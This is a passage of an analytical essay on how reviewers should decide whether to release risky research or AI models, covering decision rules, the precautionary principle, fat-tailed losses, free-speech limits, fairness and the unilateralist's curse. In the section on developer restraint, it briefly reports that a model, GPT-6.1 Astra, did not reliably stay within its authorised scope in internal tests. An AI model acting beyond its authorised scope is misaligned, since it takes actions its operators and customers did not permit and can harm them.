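A reviewer who compares expected values needs a best guess, and a guess of 0.2% favours release while 0.4% favours restraint. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help much, because in a range this wide, different ways of finding the middle give very different answers. The halfway point is about 0.53%, but the geometric midpoint is about 0.22%, which is larger than the lowest estimate and smaller than the highest by the same factor of about 4.5. If the reviewer thinks every doubling within the range is equally likely, the median is 0.22%, but the high values pull the average up to about 0.32%. Expected harm depends on the average, so restraint narrowly passes.

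A reviewer using maximin needs no best guess and chooses the option with the least bad worst case. Here that is restraint, since releasing could lose $863 million. A reviewer using minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is also restraint. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse these two rules, which agree only in special cases.

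If the experts lowered their top estimate to 0.4%, the rules would give different answers. Releasing could then lose $345 million, so maximin would still lead to restraint. But the largest regret from releasing would be $95 million, compared with $207 million from restraining, so minimax regret would lead to release.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo, while Hansson preferred maximin because he thought precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Minimax regret seems better suited to releases, since maximin ignores the bottom of the range of estimates and would give the same answer if the lowest estimate were zero.

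Maximin and minimax regret can also give strange results if the reviewer compares final outcomes instead of expected losses. The worst outcome of releasing is the disaster. But if attackers might cause the same disaster by another route, the worst outcome of restraining is the disaster plus the $250 million cost of restraint. Maximin, taken literally, would then favour release. Minimax regret would favour restraint however unlikely the release was to cause the disaster, because the regret if it did would be about $86 billion.

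*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to bad cases. One is that people can't assign precise probabilities, so they decide as if the unfavourable ones were true. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. A reviewer should say which reason applies, because better evidence affects them differently. If a laboratory trial narrowed the probability range to 0.1–0.2%, the first reason would no longer support restraint, but the second still might.

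The range can also be wrong because nobody thought of the way the harm would happen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", since it starts from a list of possible states of the world. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a state for everything missing from the list. A safe option can then be better than a risky one that does better in the listed states, if the safe option's advantage in the unlisted state, multiplied by the weight the reviewer gives that state, is large enough. This makes the case for precaution more exact, but the reviewer still has to supply the weight and the advantage with little evidence for either.

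### The precautionary principle in its weak and strong forms

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn caution about uncertain dangers into policy. Under its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, applied this to threats of serious or irreversible damage and called only for cost-effective measures. The strong form requires action against any plausible danger unless the people who want to go ahead can show that doing so is safe. In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists moved toward this form with the Wingspread statement, which put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

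*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four versions of the principle identified by the law professor Richard Stewart. The right-hand column applies each to the release of an AI model.

| Version | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation | A reviewer may restrain the release without proof of harm |
| Keep a margin of safety | The developer releases only models well below the level at which tests predict harm |
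| Use the best available technology | The developer must install the best safeguards, unless it shows there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibit | The developer can't release the model unless it shows there is no appreciable risk |

Sunstein accepts the weak form, and it is hard to reject. Applying Brennan's demand for proof in the Pentagon Papers case to dangerous technology would violate it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle in international law could, in theory, require governments to regulate AI because scientists disagree about whether it threatens human existence. It also criticizes opponents of regulation for using the same disagreement as a reason to do nothing. But the weak form only permits a reviewer to act. In the $100 billion example, it permits restraint whether the probability is 0.05% or 1%, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to restrain.

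### Sunstein's objection to the strong form

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because restraint creates dangers too. Strict drug testing protects patients from harmful drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal.

The decision about Claude Mythos Preview had the same structure. Releasing the model might have helped criminals exploit a flaw in a hospital's computers, while withholding it might have left the hospital's own staff unable to find that flaw first. Both dangers were plausible and nobody could disprove either, so a reviewer who followed the strong form could neither release the model nor withhold it.

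Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the dangers. They dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The victims of delay are easy to overlook for the same reasons.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defended the strong precautionary principle as a rule about the burden of proof, which makes firms research the dangers of their own products. This supports making developers run tests, since they have the model and the money. But ruling out an added risk of 0.29% by observation alone would take about 1,000 comparable releases without a disaster, by the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. No developer could meet that burden, so requiring it would amount to a ban. A reviewer could instead require specific evidence, such as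 a controlled trial that compares the model with what attackers can already use.

Setting a minimum standard of evidence for dangers doesn't fully answer Sunstein either. It would exclude far-fetched scenarios, but Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the dangers of a precaution may meet the same standard.

### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the principle by having people follow maximin only when four conditions are met. He adapted the conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. The table applies them to the $100 billion example and to a method for making a hypothetical pathogen unlike anything in nature.

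| Condition | $100 billion example | Unnatural pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable knowledge of the probabilities | Partly met, since experts can give a range | Met |
| People care little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees | Not met if the $250 million includes useful treatments | Probably met, since a defence against it would protect hardly anyone |
| The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes | Met | Met |
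| The dangers are realistic | Met | Met only if there is evidence that somebody could make it |

The second condition assumes that caution guarantees an acceptable minimum. This is often false for information. If three other laboratories are close to publishing the same method, refusing to publish one paper guarantees very little. Gardiner's argument is therefore strongest when a single person or institution controls the only route to the disaster.

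Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions don't help with hard cases, because most other rules would also recommend a precaution that has almost no downside and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* objects more broadly that it makes little sense to capture precaution in any single rule. Both objections are fair, but easy cases still matter. When Gardiner's conditions hold, a funder can refuse to pay for an experiment without waiting for a probability estimate that nobody can provide.

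### Steel's consistency and proportion

Steel's own solution is to require that a precaution be proportional to the danger. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. Consistency means that a version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

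Under one precautionary rule, a journal would refuse a paper whenever some scientific evidence suggests that publishing it could contribute to a pandemic. For the H5N1 papers, there was also some evidence that withholding the results could contribute to a pandemic by leaving surveillance teams unprepared. The rule is therefore inconsistent, because the same standard of evidence also counts against refusal. A journal could demand stronger evidence, which might exclude one of the two dangers, or it could redact the method from the published paper and share it with surveillance teams. Redaction would be consistent only if there were a working system for controlling access to the method, which the H5N1 reviewers lacked.

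Efficiency is hard to apply without a standard for how much of the added risk a precaution must remove. In the earlier comparison of three restraints, the six-month delay was cheapest but removed only a tenth of that risk, while redaction removed four-fifths for $10 million more. Redaction is the efficient choice only if the version also requires the precaution to remove, say, most of the added risk. If the version required removing all of it, refusal would be the efficient choice. The reviewer has to choose the standard somehow, and the obvious way is to compare costs with expected harm.

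Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected that words like "catastrophic" are too vague to trigger a rule. He also thought that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times, because Steel wants caution both in the scientific assessment and in the rule that regulators apply to it. Suppose the best estimate of the added risk is 0.1%. If the scientists double it to be safe and the reviewers double it again, it becomes 0.4%, which is above the break-even probability, without anyone explicitly deciding to be four times as cautious. Scientists should therefore report their actual estimate and its range, and leave any extra caution to the reviewers, who can state it openly.

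### When very unlikely losses dominate the sum

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may fail when the worst outcomes have no clear limit. With only a few observations, a careful analyst can't know how widely outcomes vary, and so has to give extreme outcomes more probability than the data alone suggest. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as losses grow.

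The table shows why this matters for a release. In both cases, the release adds a 0.1% chance of a loss with a present value of $100 billion. Each tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it one-fifth as likely in the fat-tailed case and one-twentieth as likely in the thin-tailed case.

| Size of loss | Expected loss, fat tail | Expected loss, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
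| $1 trillion | $200 million | $50 million |
| $10 trillion | $400 million | $25 million |
| $100 trillion | $800 million | $12.5 million |
| Total | $1.5 billion | About $188 million |

Restraint that costs $250 million is justified if the losses have a fat tail, but not if they have a thin one. More than half of the fat-tailed total comes from an event with a probability of 1 in 125,000. Adding still larger losses would increase that total without limit, while the thin-tailed total would never exceed $200 million.

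Weitzman's dismal theorem also depends on how people value consumption. He assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. With a fat tail, the expected loss is then infinite, and so is the amount society should apparently pay to avoid it.

Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Setting a maximum possible loss also removes the infinity, but then the answer depends on the maximum. In the fat-tailed case, restraint is justified if the largest possible loss is $1 trillion, but not if it is $100 billion. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. These replies do not refute his basic idea that a reviewer who leaves out extreme losses because they are unlikely may be leaving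 out most of the expected harm.

The argument is less decisive for a particular release, because only the added risk counts. A fat tail of possible pandemics doesn't show that one paper makes the worst of them more likely. Restraint may have a fat tail too, if the paper could help stop a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. An official could also justify almost any restraint by adding another row to the table, as with a very large L in Posner's formula. The reviewer should therefore ask for some evidence that the release adds to the chance of the largest losses before letting those losses decide the result.

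### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The benefits of a technology can also be extreme. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He starts by observing that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000.

Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the first year is worth it. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should never use the technology.

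How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% total risk of extinction in return for consumption 55 times as high. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

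In a second version of the model, society makes a single choice between adopting AI and continuing with 2% growth. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 and well-being today is 6, with death counting as zero, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7. A person with no other prospect of getting richer should therefore accept at most about a 14% chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption. Ordinary growth would provide part of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to about 7%.

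Longer lives change the answer because, unlike consumption, they don't lose value as people get richer. But the high figures in the last column are based on the assumption that society must take the risk now or never get the benefit. If safer research could halve death rates a few decades later, a 29% risk of extinction would be much harder to defend. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of these figures.

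Jones's tables concern AI as a whole, but a reviewer can apply his first-year comparison to a single release. At American values, a release must permanently raise everyone's consumption by about 0.6%, or $240 a year per person, to justify each 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk it adds. For a risk this small, γ makes almost no difference, so the reviewer can set aside the argument about it and ask whether one model could plausibly raise consumption by that much compared with the models already available.

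### Reporting a verdict that depends on the rule

A reviewer who can't settle which rule is right can still show whether the choice of rule matters. The report should give the break-even probability, the experts' range with any best guess, and the verdict under each rule. For a break-even probability of 0.29%, the results might be:

| Range of added risk | Best guess | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
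|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.2% | 0.05% | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.05–0.4% | 0.2% | Release | Restrain | Release |
| 0.05–1% | 0.2% | Release | Restrain | Restrain |
| 0.4–2% | 1% | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |

In the top and bottom rows, the whole range is on one side of the break-even probability, so people who disagree about how cautious to be can still agree about the release. In the other two rows, the reviewer should state which decision rule led to the verdict and what evidence would narrow the range enough to change that verdict.

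Another restraint may be better than either release or refusal. Suppose the range is 0.05–1% and the reviewer can redact the key method for $60 million, removing four-fifths of the added risk. The worst expected loss is then about $233 million, less than the $250 million cost of refusal, so redaction is the maximin choice. It is also the minimax regret choice, since its largest regret is only about $25 million. Redaction has a higher expected value than release for any best guess above about 0.09%, and a higher one than refusal throughout the range, so none of the three rules supports refusal.

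## Whether rights and fairness limit the weighing

Suppose officials estimate that an essay against vaccination would persuade enough parents to cause 500 extra deaths, and that suppressing it would have only minor drawbacks. If only expected harm matters, they should suppress it. Many people would say the government has no right to do this even if the estimate is correct. They may think some rights hold regardless of the expected harm, or that the calculation leaves out the long-run harm of letting officials suppress opinions. Jed Rubenfeld and Richard Posner argued over these two explanations in 2001 and 2002.

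### Rubenfeld and Posner on absolute rights

Rubenfeld, in *The First Amendment's Purpose* (2001), wanted courts to stop balancing speech against other interests and ask why the government made the law being challenged. If its purpose is to punish people for expressing an opinion, the law is invalid whatever interests are on the other side. If it has some other purpose, a person who breaks it to make a point gets no exemption. Rubenfeld's example was someone who car-bombs the White House as a political statement. He argued that there is no right to speak to be outweighed in this case, because the law against bombing was never directed at speech. Most people would say instead that the right is outweighed.

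Posner replied in *Pragmatism versus Purposivism in First Amendment Analysis* (2002) that judging by consequences does not require weighing them again in every case. Once judges have weighed the consequences for a whole class of cases and settled on a rule, later judges can apply it. A rule that looks absolute may therefore rest on an earlier weighing of consequences.

Posner and Rubenfeld could both protect the essay. But Posner would have a reason to reconsider the rule if strong evidence showed it was doing more harm than good, while Rubenfeld would not count that evidence at all.

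Now suppose a paper describes a working method for making a pathogen spread more easily, and expresses no opinion about anything. For Posner this is an ordinary case for weighing, because no settled rule covers it. Rubenfeld's answer is less clear. Posner summarised his position in three claims:

- The government may never regulate in order to limit the expression of opinion.
- It may regulate for any other purpose, even if speech suffers.
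- It may punish any false statement of fact.

A working method is neither an opinion nor a false statement, so the answer depends on the second claim. A ban on publishing the method is meant to prevent an epidemic, but it works by stopping one person from telling another something true. One test of the purpose is whether the government would object just as much if the author mailed samples of the virus to strangers. It surely would, which suggests that it fears the capability and not the idea. On that reading, Rubenfeld's principle allows the restraint. He might disagree, and he warned that his approach could not resolve every question in free speech law.

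The purpose test is still useful when a paper contains both a method and an opinion. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb explained the weapon to argue that official secrecy had failed. Keeping the design from foreign governments was a legitimate purpose for restraining the article, but protecting officials from embarrassment was not. The test is harder to apply when motives are mixed, since an official can sincerely believe in the danger and also be glad to silence a critic.

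The Supreme Court has officially avoided inquiring into legislative motive. Kagan's *Private Speech, Public Purpose* begins with the Court's statement in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) that Congress's purpose is no basis for striking down a law. Looking only at motive can also miss real losses. *Free Speech, Content-Based Laws, and Legislative Motives* points out that a law that doesn't mention the content of speech can restrict speech as much as one that does, if officials apply it because of what somebody said.

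The exceptions that courts already accept give Posner's side some support. Shiffrin's *Qualified Absolutism, Categorical Balancing, and New Categories* lists obscenity, fraud, perjury and copyright violations among the speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Rubenfeld can explain fraud and perjury as false statements of fact, and might say that copyright law isn't aimed at opinions, but obscenity is harder for him to explain. A simpler explanation for the whole list is that judges have decided, one category at a time, that protecting the speech would do too much harm.

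### Mill's corn dealer and Scanlon's principle

An older argument for protecting speech is that a speaker's responsibility is limited. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to print in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is the same, but the mob is about to attack and has no time to think.

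The philosopher T. M. Scanlon turned this idea into a general principle in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He held that the state can't justify a legal restriction on speech by citing the harm of coming to believe something false, or the harm people do because a speaker convinced them it was worth doing. His reason was that people who think for themselves could not let the state decide which arguments they hear. A newspaper reader who is convinced by the case against corn dealers and later burns down a barn has weighed the argument and is responsible for acting on it.

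The principle protects the essay against vaccination, since all the deaths would follow from persuasion, but it doesn't protect the paper on the pathogen method, which gives the means to someone who already wants to start an epidemic. Scanlon recognized this, and compared technical advice on cracking a safe to handing over the key to the bank. In both cases, he thought, the helper contributes to the crime even though the other person uses their own judgment. He also thought the law could stop an inventor from handing out a recipe for making nerve gas from household ingredients, just as it could stop him from handing out the gas.

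Applying Scanlon's principle in Posner's formula means leaving out the harm a text does by convincing people that an attack is worthwhile. In the first worked example, the break-even probability was 0.29%. Suppose a text adds 0.35 percentage points of risk, 0.25 because it helps people who already want to attack and 0.10 because it convinces others that an attack is worthwhile. The full 0.35 points would justify restraint, but the 0.25 that Scanlon would count would not. In practice, nobody could measure the two parts so precisely, and some harm doesn't fit either. For example, a method that makes an attack look easy may tempt a reader who had never considered one.

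Instructions also have legitimate uses that the principle was not designed to protect. Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), says that speech that can help criminals can also be valuable to people taking part in public debates or complaining about government misconduct. A researcher who says that a company's locks are unsafe may have to show how to open one to be believed. If a journal removes the method, it also removes the evidence for the researcher's opinion. The objection is weaker if independent experts can check the method and confirm the claim publicly.

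### Rights that give way to very large harms

Many people find it hard to accept that a right can never yield, or that any small net gain can override it. On a threshold view, a right holds against ordinary gains but gives way when that would prevent a large enough harm. Brennan's possible exception for a nuclear holocaust fits this view, though he also demanded proof.

Any particular threshold is hard to defend. Suppose the government may suppress a true scientific paper only if this would prevent at least 10,000 expected deaths. It could then suppress a paper that would cause 10,100, but not one that would cause 9,900, although the two are almost equally dangerous. The result also depends on how officials group the papers. If ten papers would each add 2,000 expected deaths, officials could not suppress any of them separately, but they could suppress all ten under a single rule, because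 the rule would prevent 20,000.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to the size of the harm or to the expected harm. If it applies to size, officials can override the right by describing a large enough disaster, a weakness Posner's formula shares. If it applies to expected harm, they must again estimate a small probability with very little evidence.

One way to avoid the sudden jump is to give the right extra weight. A court could require the benefits of restraint to be at least ten times its costs. In the first worked example, this would raise the break-even probability from 0.29% to about 2.9%. A defender of absolute rights would object that the right can still be outweighed, and that the choice of ten is as arbitrary as the choice of 10,000 deaths. Both objections are fair. But a multiplier at least requires people to state how much extra protection they want, and it protects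 speech from estimates that are wrong by less than a factor of ten.

### Do software and model weights count as expression?

These arguments about speech apply to AI models only if publishing a model is a form of expression. American courts first faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which is meant for machines.

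In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was expressive, because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it has no legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

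The most important recent ruling concerns files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who aren't licensed or registered gun manufacturers. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how and why they use it, and what it communicates, if anything.

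Krause rejected the comparison with music because code can make a machine do something, while a score has no purely functional use. She also used law professor Orin Kerr's observation that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it. If anything that can teach people about itself were speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and every crime.

The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files did or communicated, and it had turned down a chance to add that explanation. The ruling therefore leaves open whether any particular gun file is speech. The court refused to rehear the case in April 2026, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts.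 In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*.

Krause's test seems to count against treating model weights as expression. Rozenshtein had already argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights are not expression, because they are instructions to a computer, written as long lists of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't read. EFF, a digital rights group that helped bring the *Bernstein* case, takes the opposite view and compares limits on AI models to the old encryption controls.

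Rozenshtein probably has the better argument about weights published for people to run. The best argument for EFF's side is that researchers learn from weights by analysing them with software, but scientists also learn from viruses by studying them under a microscope, and that doesn't make a virus speech. Under Krause's test, a researcher who sends weights to a colleague to demonstrate a finding might have a stronger claim.

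Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. Publishing weights could be a protest against AI regulation. Users might also have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech. He thinks this right seldom requires access to weights, since most people use hosted models. That argument is weaker for users whom hosted models refuse to help, such as the Hugging Face team that needed an open model to analyse an attack.

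Whether a hosted model's output is speech is a separate question from whether its weights are. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider it, who doubted that a language model's words are speech. Rozenshtein's argument about weights doesn't apply to those words, because people can read them.

Even if the First Amendment covers weights, a restriction on releasing them may survive a court challenge. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was covered but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the code did. Under the *O'Brien* test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and may restrict speech no more than that interest requires. The government would have trouble defending a complete ban if a narrower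 restriction could remove most of the danger.

Volokh notes that even if source code loses its protection because computers can run it, a description of the same program in ordinary language is dangerous precisely because it communicates with people. A laboratory method is also written for people, so the law may give more protection to a paper that could help start a pandemic than to a set of model weights that would do far less harm. The legal category determines how strong the government's justification must be, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the material is.

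### Who gains and who bears the risk

Rights and fairness are both reasons to doubt a favourable cost-benefit result. The calculation adds gains and losses across people, so a release can pass even if its risks fall on people who get nothing from it.

Suppose a paper affects two groups of a million people each. People in the first group earn $60,000 a year, and the paper leads to a treatment worth $40 to each of them. People in the second group earn $6,000 a year and can't get the treatment. The paper also raises each second-group member's chance of dying in an attack by 1 in 100,000, which amounts to ten expected deaths. Each of them would pay $10 to avoid that risk.

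| How the analyst counts | Gain to the richer group | Loss to the poorer group | Net result of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person would pay | $40 million | $10 million | +$30 million |
| A poorer person's dollar counts ten times | $40 million | $100 million | −$60 million |
| Every expected death counts as $10 million | $40 million | $100 million | −$60 million |

The first row favours release partly because poor people can't afford to pay much for safety. They would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, so their value of a statistical life is only $1 million. The second row uses a distributional weight of ten because the richer group earns ten times as much. Restraint is the better choice at any weight above four.

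The third row uses the same $10 million value for every life, regardless of income. It matches the second row because, in this example, willingness to pay rises in proportion to income. An analyst should not make both adjustments at once, because that would put the loss at $1 billion and treat a poor person's death as ten times as bad as a rich person's.

Some economists would keep the first row and deal with fairness separately. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The richer group could pay the poorer group $10 million and keep $30 million. The obvious objection is that the richer group may never pay, which would leave the people at risk without compensation.

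Real compensation is a better answer, and it can work even when the harm is death. People already accept slightly dangerous jobs for higher pay. If each person in the poorer group received $15 and freely accepted the risk, much of the complaint about fairness would disappear. But the payment must come before the harm, since money can't compensate the ten people who die. The risk must also be small, because someone who would accept $15 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a 1-in-10 chance.

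Compensating people in advance for the risk of a pandemic is almost impossible. Nearly everyone in the world would be at risk, so paying each person even $10 would cost about $80 billion. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so hardly any research could go ahead.

When real consent is impossible, a reviewer can still check whether each group can expect to gain. Suppose a different paper leads to a vaccine for everyone that reduces each person's chance of death by 5 in 100,000, while the risk of misuse raises it by 1 in 100,000. The case for publishing this paper is much stronger than for the first, because everyone can expect to be safer and nobody bears the risk only for someone else's benefit.

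Sharing the benefits can sometimes turn the first kind of case into the second. Indonesia, one of the countries worst affected by H5N1, stopped sharing virus samples with the World Health Organization in 2007. Its government objected that foreign companies would use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the organisation's members adopted an agreement under which companies that receive such samples promise something in return, such as setting aside part of their vaccine production for countries that need it.

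Distributional weights can't do this, because they change only how an analyst counts the losses. If the treatment were worth $150 to each person in the richer group, release would pass the cost-benefit test even with a weight of ten, and the poorer group would still face ten expected deaths and gain nothing. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a serious risk on people solely for others' benefit would object whatever weight the analyst used.

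Restraint can be unfair in the same way. When Anthropic gave about 200 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, far more defenders had to wait, and they hadn't agreed to this either. Some people think exposing others to a new danger is worse than withholding help, which would make the waiting defenders' complaint weaker than that of the poorer group in the example. But a hospital whose computers are broken into during the delay suffers the same damage whether the cause is a new danger or withheld help, so a reviewer should also ask who bears the losses from restraint.

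## Who should decide, and how their errors can be limited

Anthropic controlled Claude Mythos Preview, so the defenders who had to wait for it had no say in the decision. Whoever controls a dangerous technology or piece of information usually decides whether to release it, without giving the people affected a say. The people who could make these decisions differ in what they know and what they stand to gain.

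| Decider | Knows most about | Stake in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The work itself | Publication helps a career |
| Journal | Scientific quality | A striking paper brings readers and prestige |
| Funder | The plan, before work begins | Wants results for its money |
| Developer | What its own model can do | Earns revenue from a release |
| Government agency | Who might attempt an attack | Takes the blame for a disaster |
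| Court | The arguments each side presents | Usually none |

Scientists, publishers, agencies and judges each lack some of the knowledge needed to estimate the added risk. Evans and colleagues argue that scientists and publishers are poorly placed to judge misuse, because doing so may take security expertise or classified information. An agency may have both, but it depends on authors and developers to explain what the material makes possible. A judge can hear from everyone and still be unable to tell which expert is right, as Warren found in the hydrogen-bomb case.

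### Why developers release too much and officials too little

Suppose a release would bring $100 million of benefits. Society should permit it if the expected harm is below $100 million. A developer that captures 20% of the benefits and would bear 2% of the harm will release it unless the expected harm exceeds $1 billion. An official who gets credit for 1% of the benefits and blame for 10% of the harm will refuse to permit it if the expected harm exceeds $10 million.

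In general, a decider who receives a share b of the benefits B and bears a share h of the harm will permit a release when the expected harm is below B × b ÷ h. The decision is right whenever b equals h, even if both are tiny. A person with no stake has no reason to favor either side, but also little reason to estimate carefully.

Evans and colleagues expect an official's shares to be unequal because, as the FDA's critics argued, people blame officials for disasters but rarely thank them for benefits. American pathogen policy doesn't fit this argument well, since the health department turned down only one of the four proposals it reviewed under its 2017 framework. A likely reason is that the department also funded such research, so it shared the credit for any success.

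If the developer and the official must both agree to a release, the stricter limit applies, so their errors don't average out. In the example, the release would go ahead only if the expected harm was below the official's limit of $10 million. If either could release it alone, the limit would be the developer's $1 billion. A government that adds an approval step to correct the developer's incentives therefore has to correct the official's as well.

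Developers sometimes hold back without an order. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. It said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

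The second decision is weak evidence that OpenAI counts strangers' losses in full, because a model that exceeds its instructions can also harm the customers who pay for it. The limits on Astra are better evidence, since the victims of a cyberattack would mostly be strangers and some customers would presumably have paid for the missing functions. But OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid blame or new regulation, and its restraint does not stop another developer from releasing a similar model.

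### The unilateralist's curse

Too many harmful releases can go ahead even if every decider cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered cases in which any member of a group can act alone. Suppose five laboratories have each made the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With n laboratories and an error rate of p, it is

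1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This can happen even if no laboratory is biased, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues compare the situation to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when the harm from a release is large compared with deciders' usual errors. The model of the curse treats each decider's estimate as the true value plus a random error. If the release is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each decider has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, and the chance that at least one of five will release it is about 58%. If it is harmful by two standard deviations, the chance of a release falls to about 11%. This is only mildly reassuring about pathogens, since the H5N1 dispute showed that experts' estimates can differ by a factor of millions.

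The calculation also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all five laboratories relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 10% than to 41%.

The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a release. If a release is useful and each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one will veto it. The table compares four ways for five people to decide, assuming each person has the same 10% chance of making either mistake.

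| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a useful release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One person decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote makes both mistakes rare, but it isn't always the best rule. If harmful and useful releases are equally common, requiring all five to agree to a release is better when a harmful release does more than about 47 times as much damage as blocking a useful one. That could easily be true of a method for causing a pandemic, but it is much less likely for a paper on an ordinary software flaw.

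### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before anybody decides. This is difficult when the evidence is the dangerous information, and people may still disagree after seeing it.

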